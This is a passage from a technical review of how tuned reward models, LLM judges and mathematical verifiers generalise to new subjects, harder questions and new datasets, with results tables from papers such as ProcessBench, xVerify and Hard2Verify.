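The most striking result is in the fourth row, where tuning the model on puzzles made it choose the tempting wrong answer to logic questions more often than before, even though it could learn to judge those questions perfectly. The fifth row shows the opposite result from the same kind of tuning data, so the subject of the tuning questions alone doesn't determine what carries over. Some of the probes are unusual, since few people ask for wrong answers on purpose, but an answer evaluator does have to catch misconceptions and tempting errors.

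Clymer and colleagues looked for a common cause. The untuned model chooses whichever response is more predictable to it as text. The tuned reward models matched that choice more often (on 70% of the target examples) than they chose the correct response (66%).

The simplest explanation would be that tuning taught the model to prefer predictable text, since the more predictable response was the better one 78% of the time in the source data for the large shifts. If so, reward models should share more of the untuned model's mistakes when predictability was a better guide to quality in their tuning data. The researchers found only a weak relationship, with a correlation of 0.2. They suggest instead that tuning teaches models to rely on features that are common in ordinary text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, but they call the evidence for this weak.

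As the base model grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters, accuracy improved on the large shifts, but average accuracy on the probing shifts did not. The larger reward models also shared more of their mistakes with the untuned versions.

### High scores on familiar questions

Accuracy on familiar data was also a poor guide to which tuning method would generalise. Clymer and colleagues compared methods on a benchmark of 15 difficult shifts. LoRA had the highest accuracy when tuned and tested on the same kind of data, at 94%, but its differential elicitation on the shifts was only 4%, out of a possible 48%. Mass Mean Shift had 86% accuracy on familiar data and a differential elicitation of 12%. It measures the average difference in the model's internal activity between good and bad responses, then judges a new pair by whether the difference in activity between the two responses points the same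 way. The model's weights stay unchanged.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRA because the researchers chose the 15 shifts partly for standard fine-tuning's poor performance on them, which gave other methods an advantage. Over the large shifts, the two methods tied at 7%. Mass Mean Shift was also close to random guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 shifts. The result shows that a developer can't choose a method by its in-distribution score, but it doesn't show that Mass Mean Shift is better in general.

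One of the 15 shifts shows how a perfect record on familiar data can mislead. The better response was always the shorter one in the tuning data and always the longer one in the test data. On the test data, LoRA did no better than the untuned model and far worse than choosing at random. Even when the researchers replaced 10% of the tuning data with examples from the test distribution, the model still preferred short responses. This was unusual, since for most of the shifts they tested this way, adding 6 such examples to a tuning set of about 650 changed the results completely.

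None of these experiments changed only the questions. When the researchers moved from programming to history, the answers changed too, and ChatGPT had written many of the bad ones after being told to make their faults hard to spot. A reward model may have failed on a target because of unfamiliar questions, unfamiliar kinds of wrong answer, or both.

### When tuning makes a judge worse

In most of these experiments, tuning helped on new questions, though less than on familiar ones, but it can also do harm. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) tuned two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, to score answers from 1 to 5. They translated the tuning data, 100,000 scored answers, so that the judges could learn from English, Spanish and Basque together. They tested the judges on RECON, which was built the same way as the tuning data,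 and on FLASK, in which people had scored 2,000 answers. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and the labels.

| Judge and language | RECON, untuned | RECON, tuned | FLASK, untuned | FLASK, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, English | 0.526 | 0.841 | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| 8B, Spanish | 0.501 | 0.723 | 0.193 | 0.258 |
| 8B, Basque | 0.460 | 0.735 | 0.213 | 0.308 |
| 70B, English | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.594 | 0.440 |
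| 70B, Spanish | 0.705 | 0.856 | 0.476 | 0.350 |
| 70B, Basque | 0.750 | 0.831 | 0.424 | 0.336 |

Tuning improved both judges on RECON in every language. On FLASK it improved the small judge but made the large one worse. A developer who validated the 70B judge only on RECON would have seen it improve from 0.803 to 0.900 in English and released a judge that was much worse than the original on FLASK. Even after tuning, the small judge did worse than the untuned large one in all three languages.

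The large judge's scores suggest that tuning made it worse at judging whether an answer was right, though somewhat better at judging style. Its agreement with people fell on logical correctness and factual accuracy, and rose slightly on conciseness and readability. It also gave the top score of 5 to more of the answers in FLASK with each pass through the tuning data.

The two test sets differ partly in their labels. RECON's labels are the target scores GPT-4o used when writing the answers, while FLASK's come from human raters. This affects any comparison of a judge's scores on the two sets. The label difference can't by itself explain why tuning made the 70B judge worse on FLASK, because the tuned and untuned versions were scored against the same human labels. But tuning may have trained the judge to use a different scoring standard from the one people use, which would be a concept shift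 rather than a failure on unfamiliar questions.

The effect of tuning also depends on the measure. Zubiaga and colleagues report the mean squared error, which rises when scores are too high or too low, even if the answers are in the right order. Tuning raised the small judge's correlation in English but also raised its error from 3.16 to 3.84. It lowered the large judge's correlation in Basque but reduced its error from 2.50 to 2.08. The claim that tuning helps small judges and harms large ones therefore holds for how they rank answers, but not consistently for the scores themselves.

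Two other results fit the pattern that tuning can raise or lower a judge's score on new questions. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model tuned to judge answers about images on one benchmark improved by 14% on another. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a judge tuned by reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects scored 58.1% on chat questions outside those subjects, slightly below the 59.4% of its untuned base. The paper's proposed method, which trains a specialist judge for each subject and then uses all of them to train one model, reached 61.0%. The differences in *RM-OPD* are small enough that they need confirmation on other test sets.

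Some experiments change the task format between training and testing. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested two judges on a held-out benchmark of pairwise answer comparisons, a format missing from their tuning data. The judge trained by supervised fine-tuning did badly, while the one trained by reinforcement learning adapted much better. The paper attributes the first judge's failure to overfitting to task formats. The comparison may therefore reveal little about how either judge would handle a new subject in a familiar format.

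### A near-perfect score from a shortcut

The clearest case of a shortcut comes from judges that locate errors. When an AI agent fails at a task, a developer may ask a judge to read the transcript and name the step that caused the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 such transcripts from an agent that plays text-based games. Each has 30 steps, one of which contains an error that the benchmark's makers deliberately caused.

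One experiment tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, to find the faulty step, and repeated the tuning with a second random seed to give four judges. No task was used for both tuning and testing. The four judges scored between 99.7% and 100%, while GPT-4.1, which was not tuned for the task, scored 58.8%. By the usual standard for unseen questions, the judges generalised almost perfectly.

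But in 310 of the 311 transcripts, the agent's written reasoning, which normally appeared at every step, stopped after the faulty step because of how the benchmark's makers had inserted the error. A judge can therefore find the faulty step 99.7% of the time by choosing the last step that has any written reasoning, without reading any of the text.

To test whether the judges relied on this, Xu and Gao had another model write plausible reasoning for the steps after the error, while keeping the task and the faulty step the same.

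| Judge | Accuracy lost when the reasoning continues |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned (two runs) | 97.7 and 99.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned (two runs) | 35.7 and 30.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untuned | 9.0 points |

The added text made the task slightly harder for all the judges, but this accounts for at most about 9 points of the loss. The rest came from tuning. Further checks on one judge of each size support this. Adding a stock sentence to every step before the error left the stopping point unchanged and did not lower their scores. Rewording the faulty step did not lower them either.

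The tuned judges chose the new last step in at most 8.4% of their answers, and most of their other wrong answers picked a different step after the error. A researcher who checked only whether the judges followed the cue to its new position would have concluded that they hardly used it.

The larger judge kept an accuracy of about 64% to 69%, still higher than GPT-4.1's score on the altered transcripts. It may have learned something about errors as well as the shortcut. It may also have used a second clue, since a simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step in isolation picked the faulty step in all 311 original transcripts.

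Testing on unseen tasks could not expose the problem, because every task had gone through the same process of inserting errors. The shortcut failed only when the transcripts changed, so the shift was in the material being judged, not in the questions. The audit of tuned judges covers only one agent and one way of creating errors, so the size of the losses may not be typical.

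## Tests on questions harder than the training questions

Most tests of evaluators on harder questions use mathematics. Mathematics datasets often rate problems by difficulty. MATH, for example, sorts competition problems into five levels. A computer can check most final answers, so researchers can label answers to problems that few people could grade. Solutions also break into steps, so an evaluator can judge the working as well as the result. Clymer and colleagues ran one of the few tests outside mathematics, in which evaluators were trained on easy pattern puzzles and tested on hard ones.

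### Outcome verifiers and process verifiers

An outcome verifier scores a whole solution, and a process verifier scores each step. Researchers usually call them outcome and process reward models because their scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained an outcome verifier and a process verifier from GPT-4. For the outcome verifier, GPT-4 wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a program labelled them by checking the final answer. This needs no human labelling, but it counts a solution as correct when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. For the process verifier, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first bad step in most of them. Their labels show where a solution goes wrong, which an outcome verifier has to learn from many examples.

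To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If a verifier multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct, and each probability is 0.98, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.67. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so scores can fall with difficulty even if the verifier judges each step equally well. A cut-off of 0.7 chosen on easy problems would reject the twenty-step solution.

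Labelling steps by hand is slow, so many developers use Math-Shepherd, an automatic method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). A model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six out of eight do, the label is 0.75. These labels are likely to become less accurate as problems get harder. A sound first step on an olympiad problem gets a label of zero if no continuation reaches the answer, and a faulty step gets a high label if the model often reaches the right answer anyway.

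### Fresh exam questions

Lightman and colleagues trained their verifiers on MATH problems and tested them on exams newer than GPT-4's pretraining data. Three were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school students take for university credit, and the rest were from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two school mathematics competitions. GPT-4 wrote 100 answers to each question. Best-of-100 picks the answer that the verifier scores highest, while majority voting, which needs no verifier, picks the most common final answer. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer.

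| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | Outcome verifier | Process verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224, but the exams add up to 234.)

The process verifier beat majority voting on every exam. The outcome verifier beat majority voting only on the AMC questions, which are the most like its training problems. The samples are small, so its 11-point loss to majority voting on AP calculus amounts to five questions, but it also lost on the other two AP exams.

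This mainly tested the verifier on new subjects and new questions. MATH already contains difficult competition problems, and Lightman and colleagues call the shift modest. They also report how often the chosen answer was right, which can differ from how often the verifier's judgements were right.

### How a less accurate evaluator can still help

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to an easy question and 100 to a hard one, and a verifier accepts or rejects each. The developer then picks one of the accepted answers at random. All the figures are invented.

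| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers among the 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Correct answers accepted | 72 | 16 |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 4 | 24 |
| Verifier's accuracy | 88% | 72% |
| Chance that a random answer is right | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a random accepted answer is right | 95% | 40% |

The verifier's sensitivity falls from 90% on the easy question to 80% on the hard one, its specificity from 80% to 70%, and its accuracy from 88% to 72%. Yet it raises the chance of picking a right answer by 20 points on the hard question and only 15 on the easy one, because the easy one leaves less room for improvement. Whether 72% accuracy is good enough depends on the use. On the hard question, the verifier doubles the chance of picking a right answer, but a student who trusted its approval would be wrong 60% of the time.

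An evaluator that returns scores can fail as a verifier and still choose well between answers, because choosing depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose five answers to a hard problem score 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and only the first is correct. A cut-off of 0.5 rejects them all, but picking the highest score gives the correct answer.

When an evaluator selects one answer from many candidates, a single badly overrated answer can win. If one wrong answer in 1,000 gets a near-perfect score, the chance that a sample includes such an answer is about 1% for ten wrong answers and 63% for 1,000. Lightman and colleagues saw a mild case of this on the easiest fifth of their MATH test problems, where the outcome verifier's choices got slightly worse as the number of candidates grew, but the process verifier's did not.

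### Trained on levels 1 to 3, used on levels 4 and 5

The clearest experiment on difficulty alone is in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which trained evaluators on levels 1 to 3 of MATH and used them to choose answers to problems at levels 4 and 5. The evaluators and the models writing the answers were versions of Llemma, a mathematical LLM, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The main selection method was weighted voting, which adds up the evaluator's scores for solutions that reach the same final answer.

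One example is a level 5 problem that asks for the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The answer is 10 metres, but 139 solutions gave 36 and only 99 gave 10. The evaluator's scores added up to 11.3 for the wrong answer and 23.7 for the right one, so weighted voting chose the right answer and majority voting did not. The correct solutions still scored only 0.24 on average, and a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected more than half of them.

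Sun and colleagues picked that example to illustrate the method, but weighted voting also beat majority voting over the whole test set, and its lead was larger on the harder problems. With 1,024 candidates per problem, a 34B model reached 52.5% across all levels. Majority voting over 256 candidates from a 34B model trained on the same easy levels reached 46.0% at best, though some of the difference may come from the larger number of candidates.

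Sun and colleagues also ran a programming experiment, which gives an estimate of how much of the evaluator's usefulness carried over to harder problems. They trained an outcome verifier on introductory problems and had it choose among 16 programs for each harder one. A perfect evaluator would pick a correct program whenever there was one. The table below shows the results for the 34B models, and its last column divides the verifier's improvement over a single program by the improvement a perfect evaluator would achieve.

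| Problems | One program | Evaluator's choice of 16 | At least one of 16 correct | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory (training level) | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% | 44% |
| Interview | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% | 42% |
| Competition | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 17% |

By this measure, the evaluator did almost as well on interview problems as on introductory ones. The competition figure looks worse, but it is based on one extra problem solved out of 100. For the 7B models, the shares were 29%, 44% and 50%, so there is no consistent decline with difficulty.

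Sun and colleagues also found that a more accurate evaluator was not always better at choosing answers. Their 7B process verifier judged 80.4% of individual steps correctly, against 64.3% for the outcome verifier, but it was less accurate about whether the final answer was correct, at 63.5% against 71.7%. The two were about equally good at choosing answers, with the process verifier slightly ahead on hard problems. An evaluator trained on both kinds of label chose better than either. These accuracy figures mix easy and hard problems, so they do not measure a generalisation gap.

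The evidence is weaker for using such evaluators as a training signal. Sun and colleagues trained a 7B model by reinforcement learning on problems of all levels, with the process verifier supplying the only reward on the hard ones. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy test problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. Training only on easy problems, with rewards for correct final answers and no evaluator, gave 14.1% on the hard test problems. There are about 260 of these, so using the evaluator led to about two more correct answers. With another dataset and training method, adding hard problems scored by the evaluator lowered accuracy on hard test problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

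### Finding the first mistake

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, point out that best-of-N results can depend heavily on which model writes the candidates. *SAPO* (2026) also calls such results an unreliable test of process verifiers and prefers to check their verdicts on individual steps. ProcessBench is the best-known test of this kind. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 LLMs from the Qwen and Llama families. For each one, the evaluator must name the first faulty step or state that there is none.

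The problems come from four datasets, which range in difficulty from GSM8K (school level) through MATH to two olympiad collections. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the solutions. Up to five experts marked each solution, and at least three had to agree. The researchers dropped about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed.

| Dataset | Solutions | Faulty steps despite a correct final answer | First three experts agree, faulty solutions | First three experts agree, sound solutions |
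|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The third column shows that on school problems, solutions with a correct final answer almost always had sound working, but on the hardest set more than half of them contained an error. This matters for training evaluators, because a label based on the final answer did not reliably show whether the reasoning on the hardest set was sound. The last two columns show that expert labels were also less reliable on harder problems, even after the researchers had removed the most disputed cases.

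ProcessBench scores an evaluator by the harmonic mean of two accuracies, $a$ on faulty solutions and $b$ on sound ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}.$$

An evaluator that approves everything has $a = 0$ and scores zero. The proportion of faulty solutions rises with difficulty but has no direct effect on the score.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that most process verifiers available in 2024 failed to generalise beyond GSM8K and MATH. Many had learned from automatic labels like Math-Shepherd's. General LLMs prompted to criticise each step, without tuning for the task, did better. So did a verifier they tuned on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, which suggests that the automatic labels were part of the problem.

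More recent results show the same drop. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that a verifier trained on labels from sampled continuations scored 38.8 on the MATH part of ProcessBench but 17.9 and 18.9 on the two olympiad parts. A verifier trained with PAV, which rewards a step for raising the chance of success, fell from 43.8 to 27.6 and 23.1. Part of the drop may be because the error is harder to find in the olympiad sets, where faulty solutions have about nine steps, compared with seven in MATH.

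In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new training method beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an older verifier, on the MATH part of the comparison. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall score, which the paper attributes to the large number of step labels it was trained on.

### Olympiad proofs by stronger models

Most ProcessBench problems have a single short answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be closer to the work of the best models. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions.

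Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B, a general LLM, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 had the highest Hard2Verify score of the 29 models tested, at 69.7. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Harder questions explain only part of the Qwen verifier's 41-point drop. The solutions also came from stronger models, and the markers were strict about unsupported steps. The choice of solution writer mattered, since GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, acting as verifiers, all found errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the two stronger models.

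Weak verifiers failed by approving almost everything. Judging from its scores, Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 10% of the incorrect ones. This fits what Zhou and colleagues found with untuned verifiers, whose specificity depended mostly on who wrote the answer. Many of the missed errors were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter verifier, accepted the proof.

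Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its score for judging individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over several quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether checking is easier than solving by having the three writers judge their own solutions. The share of steps judged correctly was usually higher than the share written correctly, which the researchers take as a hopeful sign for verifiers weaker than the models they check. But this is an easy test to pass. A verifier that approves every step is right as often as the writer was, so any verifier that rejects more wrong steps than correct ones does better than the writer.

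### Evaluators with a reference answer

An evaluator that has a reference answer can often avoid doing the hard mathematics. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5, without any tuning, to grade LLM answers to 339 questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, including 78 that more than three quarters of examinees got wrong. GPT-5 saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the LLM's final answer was equivalent.

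Park and colleagues checked GPT-5's grading against a program's on the 227 questions with whole-number answers. The program could extract a final answer from 70,431 responses, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 99.31% of them. Most of the 483 disagreements seem to be errors by the program. Only 20 were among the 44,982 responses where the final answer was clearly marked or stood alone. The other 463 were on long responses where the program had to guess which number was the answer.

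Whole-number answers are the easiest to compare, however. The other 112 questions have answers such as fractions and algebraic expressions, for which Park and colleagues had no automatic check. They also did not break the agreement down by how hard the questions were for people. The result therefore shows that whole-number answers are easy to grade across the exam as a whole, but it does not rule out an effect of difficulty.

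A reference helps much less when the answers take more complicated forms. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested evaluators on 750 responses to 250 problems. Half of the problems have answers in formats that automatic checkers tend to mishandle, and Llama-3.1-8B solves each of the others less than 5% of the time.

| Evaluator | Has the reference | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
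|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest matching program | Yes | 10.1% | 99.7% | 53.6% |
| Best matching program | Yes | 68.4% | 100.0% | 83.7% |
| General-verifier, a tuned LLM | Yes | 49.5% | 93.7% | 70.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cut-off 1 | No | 91.7% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cut-off 3 | No | 84.2% | 66.5% | 75.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cut-off 7 | No | 62.4% | 81.9% | 71.9% |

The tuned verifier rejected half of the correct answers even though it had the reference answer. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that did not have the reference answer, was more accurate at all three cut-offs, although it accepted many more wrong answers. One matching program did best overall, but two others did worse than the tuned verifier, so a program's advantage depends on how well it handles these formats.

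Tao and colleagues then combined the two kinds of evaluator, using a matching program to sort answers into accepted and rejected, and the reward model only to rank the answers within each group. A model trained with this signal scored 66.3 on hard-to-verify problems, against 57.1 with the program alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. As in the selection example, the reward model's ranking was useful even where its judgements of whether answers were correct were unreliable.

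General LLMs given a reference answer may cope better with complicated answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 and the matching program math-verify disagreed, and o3 matched the human labels in 94% of them. This figure does not measure o3's overall accuracy, because the sample excludes any answer that both misjudged in the same way.

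Even a perfect comparison with the reference answer can't detect a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, which ProcessBench found to be common on olympiad problems. *PRIME* (2026) tested whether this matters for training. Using gpt-oss-120B as the verifier, it compared rewards for a correct final answer alone with rewards that also required sound reasoning. Requiring sound reasoning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, from 21.0% to 29.6%.

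## Tests of finished evaluators on new subjects and datasets

A developer who downloads a finished evaluator usually knows only the scores its designers published. Other groups test it on their own datasets. These outside tests are closer to real use than the experiments in the last two sections, but they are less controlled, because a new dataset usually changes the questions, answers and marking rules all at once.

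### xVerify on its designers' own tests

xVerify is a family of 14 verifiers, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, that compare an LLM's answer with a reference answer. Chen and colleagues tuned them on about 43,000 examples from 17 question sets, with answers by 15 LLMs. They tested the verifiers on other examples from those sources, and on their generalisation set, with its seven other question sets and four additional LLMs.

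The xVerify models were 96.9% to 97.5% accurate on the ordinary test set and 95.5% to 96.7% accurate on the generalisation set, an average drop of 1.0 point. GPT-4o, which was not tuned for the task, went from 96.4% to 96.2%. The 7-billion-parameter xVerify was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-4o on familiar question sets but only 0.2 points more accurate on new ones, where the smallest xVerify was less accurate than GPT-4o.

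The new question sets resemble those used for tuning. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of part of MMLU, which was in the tuning data, so some of its questions may also have been used for tuning. C-Eval is a Chinese multiple-choice exam much like CMMLU, another tuning set. About 81% of the answers in the generalisation set came from LLMs that had also written answers for the tuning data. Multiple-choice and classification questions make up 48% of the generalisation set, and for these the verifier mostly has to match an option or a label.

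The mathematics questions give a less reassuring picture, at least by one measure.

| Mathematics questions only | Accuracy, test set | Accuracy, generalisation set | F1, test set | F1, generalisation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 94.6% | 91.9% | 93.7% | 80.0% |
| xVerify-7B | 96.4% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-32B | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 87.9% |

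F1 here combines precision and sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Unlike accuracy, this metric gives no credit for rejecting wrong answers, so it can fall because a smaller share of a set's answers are correct. The published scores imply that 43% to 46% of the mathematics answers were correct in the test set, compared with 20% to 24% in the generalisation set.

The change in mix explains only part of the smallest verifier's drop. It made 157 errors on the 1,948 mathematics answers in the generalisation set. With an F1 of 80%, the formula gives

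$$TP = \frac{0.80 \times 157}{2 \times (1 - 0.80)} = 314.$$

The larger verifiers' scores imply that between 391 and 465 answers were correct, so the smallest verifier accepted 68% to 80% of the correct answers. The same calculation for the test set gives 88% to 94%. If the smallest verifier's error rates had not changed, the new mix of correct and wrong answers would have lowered its F1 to about 88% at worst. The rest of the fall came from its rejecting a larger share of the correct answers. This hardly affects accuracy, because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong and the verifier still rejected nearly all of those.

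### The same verifiers on expert-level science

Li and colleagues tested four of the xVerify models on VerifyBench, their set of 3,989 expert-level questions. The LLM QwQ-32B wrote all the answers. The table shows accuracy when the verifiers read the whole answer and had to reply with a short verdict.

| Subject | Four xVerify models | Three untuned Qwen2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.6–83.0% | 78.2–81.0% |
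| Chemistry | 94.8–96.4% | 85.6–90.1% |
| Biology | 86.8–90.0% | 54.6–68.7% |
| Physics | 91.6–93.8% | 86.7–95.4% |
| Overall | 88.8–91.0% | 83.5–85.3% |

The four xVerify models scored 6 to 7 points lower overall, and 12 to 13 points lower in mathematics, than they had on the designers' generalisation set. Their sensitivity was at least 90% in the other three subjects but only 54% to 65% in mathematics, where they rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

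The untuned models were almost as accurate as xVerify in mathematics, so xVerify's low score there is probably due largely to the difficulty of the set. In biology, however, the weakest xVerify model was 18 points ahead of the best Qwen2.5 model, so the tuning evidently helped there, even though the tuning data were not mainly about science. The comparison is rough, because none of the xVerify models in the test was tuned from one of these Qwen2.5 models.

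The accuracy of untuned judges can also vary widely between subjects. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, was right 91% of the time in physics and 55% in biology. If a tuned evaluator does much better in one subject than in another, the difference may come from its base model or from the questions.

Li and colleagues describe about 1,000 questions per subject, but the overall scores make sense only if biology has far fewer, so the biology figures are less certain. The sensitivity figures for the untuned models are also hard to trust. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's sensitivity was 92% with an output limit of 8 tokens and 48% with a limit of 4,000, yet its accuracy was about 78% both times. The range of sensitivity across the xVerify models was the same under both limits.

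### What changed between the two tests

The raw losses can't be put down to harder questions alone, because almost everything else changed too.

| | xVerify's generalisation set | VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | From product reviews to competition mathematics | University and competition level |
| Question format | 48% multiple choice or classification | Varied, often open-ended answers |
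| Answer writers | 19 LLMs, mostly small | QwQ-32B |
| Answer length | Mixed; the designers call 6,000 characters "extremely long" | 4,553 tokens on average |
| Rule for names | Short answers must match exactly | Synonyms count, such as "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" |

The longer answers and different rules for names are unlikely to explain the trouble with mathematics. An average VerifyBench answer is about three times as long as one that xVerify's designers considered extremely long. But when Li and colleagues gave the verifiers only the extracted final answer, the best xVerify model did slightly worse overall (89.1%, against 91.0% with the full answer), so reading long answers was evidently not its main difficulty. The rules for names differ most in chemistry and biology, where xVerify accepted at least 90% of the correct answers.

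A more likely cause is the form of the final answers. In one VerifyBench physics question, the reference gives the path of a particle as

$$y = \tfrac{2}{3}x - \tfrac{20}{3},$$

while QwQ-32B's answer is

$$x = \tfrac{3}{2}y + 10.$$

These equations describe the same line, but the verifier has to rearrange one of them to establish this. A verifier that can't do so tends to reject the answer, which lowers sensitivity. The smallest xVerify model showed the same weakness on its designers' own mathematics questions. Neither group tested this explanation directly, for example by rewriting the answers in a familiar form and running the verifiers again.

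### A rival verifier and two more benchmarks

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a competing family of verifiers and a benchmark called VerifierBench. It also used the hard part of a different group's benchmark, which has the same name as Li and colleagues' VerifyBench. The table lists it as "the other VerifyBench". All the figures are accuracies.

| Verifier | VerifierBench, overall | VerifierBench, mathematics | The other VerifyBench, hard part |
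|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 79.8% | 61.7% | 77.9% |
| xVerify-8B | 80.8% | 64.3% | 83.2% |
| xVerify-9B | 79.0% | 64.3% | 83.2% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0% | 76.3% | 87.4% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 84.1% | 89.7% |

xVerify's scores of around 80% look poor next to its designers' 95%, but Liu and colleagues chose the VerifierBench questions to be hard to grade. They started with over 1.3 million answers and had three Qwen2.5 models judge them. They discarded the answers on which all three agreed, then had DeepSeek-V3 judge the rest several times with different instructions. Answers with consistent verdicts went into the tuning data. People labelled the remaining ones, which mostly became the test set. A verifier could therefore do badly on VerifierBench and still be reliable on ordinary answers, most of which would never have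 passed the filter.

The filter also makes some comparisons unfair. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 are at a disadvantage because their own disagreements determined which answers stayed in. CompassVerifier has an advantage because its tuning data came from the same pool as the test. On the other VerifyBench, which is more neutral, CompassVerifier-32B's lead over the best xVerify model shrinks from 10.0 points to 6.5. The 7B version's lead shrinks from 6.7 to 4.9, and the 3B version's stays at 4.2. Most of CompassVerifier's lead therefore carried over to a dataset that its designers had not built. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do little out-of-distribution testing, because few suitable public datasets exist.

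Part of xVerify's loss on VerifierBench may be concept shift, since xVerify can lose marks for applying the rules it learned where they conflict with the benchmark's. xVerify's annotators were told to accept any mathematically equivalent answer. Liu and colleagues mark an equivalent expression wrong if the question asked for it to be simplified and the model didn't simplify it. The rules also differ for truncated answers. xVerify's annotators could accept one if it had already given a clear result, whereas VerifierBench has a separate "invalid" label for truncated and other abnormal outputs, which counts as incorrect in these scores.

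Liu and colleagues also changed the instructions while keeping the questions and answers the same. CompassVerifier lost 1.2 to 2.9 points when given the other benchmark's instructions instead of its own. The xVerify models failed to follow the new instructions at all, so they have no score. The untuned Qwen2.5-72B also fell, from 78.5% to 63.0%, so tuning isn't the only source of this sensitivity to instructions.

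### Four judges on one another's test sets

A similar problem affects the best-known evidence that tuned judges generalise badly. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) ran each of four early Llama-based judges on the others' test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus scores a single answer from 1 to 5, and Auto-J is tuned to do both.

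The table's first three columns give the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the label, and the last gives the correlation with the reference scores.

| Judge | JudgeLM's set (pairs) | PandaLM's set (pairs) | Auto-J's set (pairs) | Prometheus's set (single scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
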